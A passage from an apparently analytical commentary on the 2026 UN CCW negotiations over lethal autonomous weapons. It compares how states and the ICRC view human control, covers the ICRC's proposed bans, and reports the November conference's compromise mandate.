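The chair had proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Ireland wanted to add that they must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. The replies, recorded in the first of these transcripts, differed.

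| State | May human control end at release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Yes | People can exercise judgment through design, operating limits, planning and activation |
| Singapore | Yes, at least for air defence | Nobody can intervene meaningfully within seconds |
| Canada | Sometimes | People may act before or during an attack, depending on the context |
| Norway | Sometimes, but not if the law requires a new assessment | The duty of constant care continues as circumstances change |
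| Pakistan | Not merely because someone expected the attack to be lawful | People must also be able to constrain what the weapon does |

Israel objected to the chair's proposal because it feared that the proposal would require a human determination for each use of a weapon, which in Israel's view the law doesn't demand. Norway and Pakistan objected because they feared that, under it, one determination before launch would be enough.

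Pakistan explained its objection by distinguishing care from capacity, meaning an ability to act that no amount of diligence can replace. If the text required only care, a diligent commander would have done his duty whatever the weapon could do. Wood would accept much of that, since he thinks a user who takes sensible precautions keeps control even if the weapon hits the wrong object.

None of the five asked for constant direct control. Pakistan and Norway supported wording that ruled it out, and the ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The dispute is therefore mainly about long missions, where the circumstances may change after release.

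Singapore's objection to the Irish wording is convincing for a gun that must stop a missile in seconds, but much less for a munition that searches for hours. Norway answered that it wasn't asking for supervision throughout, only that people be able to apply a judgment to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. A crew that switches on a defensive gun for one minute can make all the necessary judgments beforehand. An army that sends a Harpy over a populated coast probably can't, so under Norway's wording it would need a communications link to the weapon, a shorter mission or a different place.

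The adopted report is closer to Israel's answer than to Pakistan's. Italy told the preparatory meeting that people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly" under the agreed text. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The report's approach resembles the Pentagon's directive, which also relies on judgment before release, and is compatible with Wood's account. The report doesn't require a new decision for each attack, which Roff and Moyes would.

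"Indirectly" could cover substantial human involvement or very little, though. Nigeria warned against "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh against involvement that becomes merely remote or procedural. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary on the report, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which seems a fair question about the clauses on control too.

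### The ICRC's proposed rules

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. The second ban would cover weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", according to an ICRC working paper for the August session (2026), so an army couldn't avoid it by pointing an anti-vehicle weapon at soldiers. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against targets that are military objectives by nature, with limits on duration, area and scale.

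The first ban is close to the experts' clause on effects that nobody can anticipate. The second ban goes well beyond what governments have agreed. It would have forbidden the attack near Bakhmut if, as the drone maker said, the drones found the soldiers by themselves. It would still allow a Harpy to destroy a radar even if the strike might kill the crew beside it, because the radar is the target.

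A weapon with no link could comply with these rules in some places. In 2021 the ICRC also recommended effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. If a treaty required all of that for every weapon, the Harpy would not comply anywhere. The ICRC's September position is more flexible because it concerns control over effects. The ICRC still insisted, as in the draft, that users must be able to deactivate a weapon, even if they never need to.

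### The November conference

The experts asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons, Khaama Press reports. Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

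Russia had set out its objections in September. It thinks existing law fully applies to these weapons, sees no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions, and expects the weapons to reduce the harm of war. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March. Reuters also reported, in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* in The Straits Times, that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules and that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment.

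At the preparatory meeting in September, the United States praised the elements on control and asked for the talks to continue under a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and perhaps specialist subgroups, to work out how the law applies. Austria told the same meeting that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve what the experts had left open, and that different national interpretations could undermine the law.

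Austria has a good point about interpretation. Existing law binds everyone who launches an autonomous weapon, but lawyers still disagree about how many strikes make up one attack and whether an army may avoid the duty to cancel an attack by leaving out a communications link. Each country could answer both questions differently in its national guidelines. But a treaty wouldn't necessarily do better. If it used the experts' present language, which gives no figures and leaves "indirect" control undefined, most of that disagreement would continue.

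The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to the conference's president, Julien Thoni (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take, Anews reports. They may recommend a binding protocol, but the states would have to agree to it by consensus.

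Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", although the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Anews quotes the ICRC as regretting a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said delay would put civilians at risk. It also objected that governments had held many of the discussions without observers.

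Support for a treaty grew during the year but was not unanimous. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 midway through the November conference. According to the ICRC, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported an October resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because some members of the Assembly don't belong to the CCW, and a state can vote for negotiations without committing to a binding result.

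Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another place to negotiate, since no single state can block a vote there. Russia, India and South Africa warned in September against moving the subject elsewhere or creating parallel processes, though South Africa supports negotiations. Governments faced a similar choice over anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. After the CCW produced only restrictions, many negotiated the Ottawa ban outside it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.
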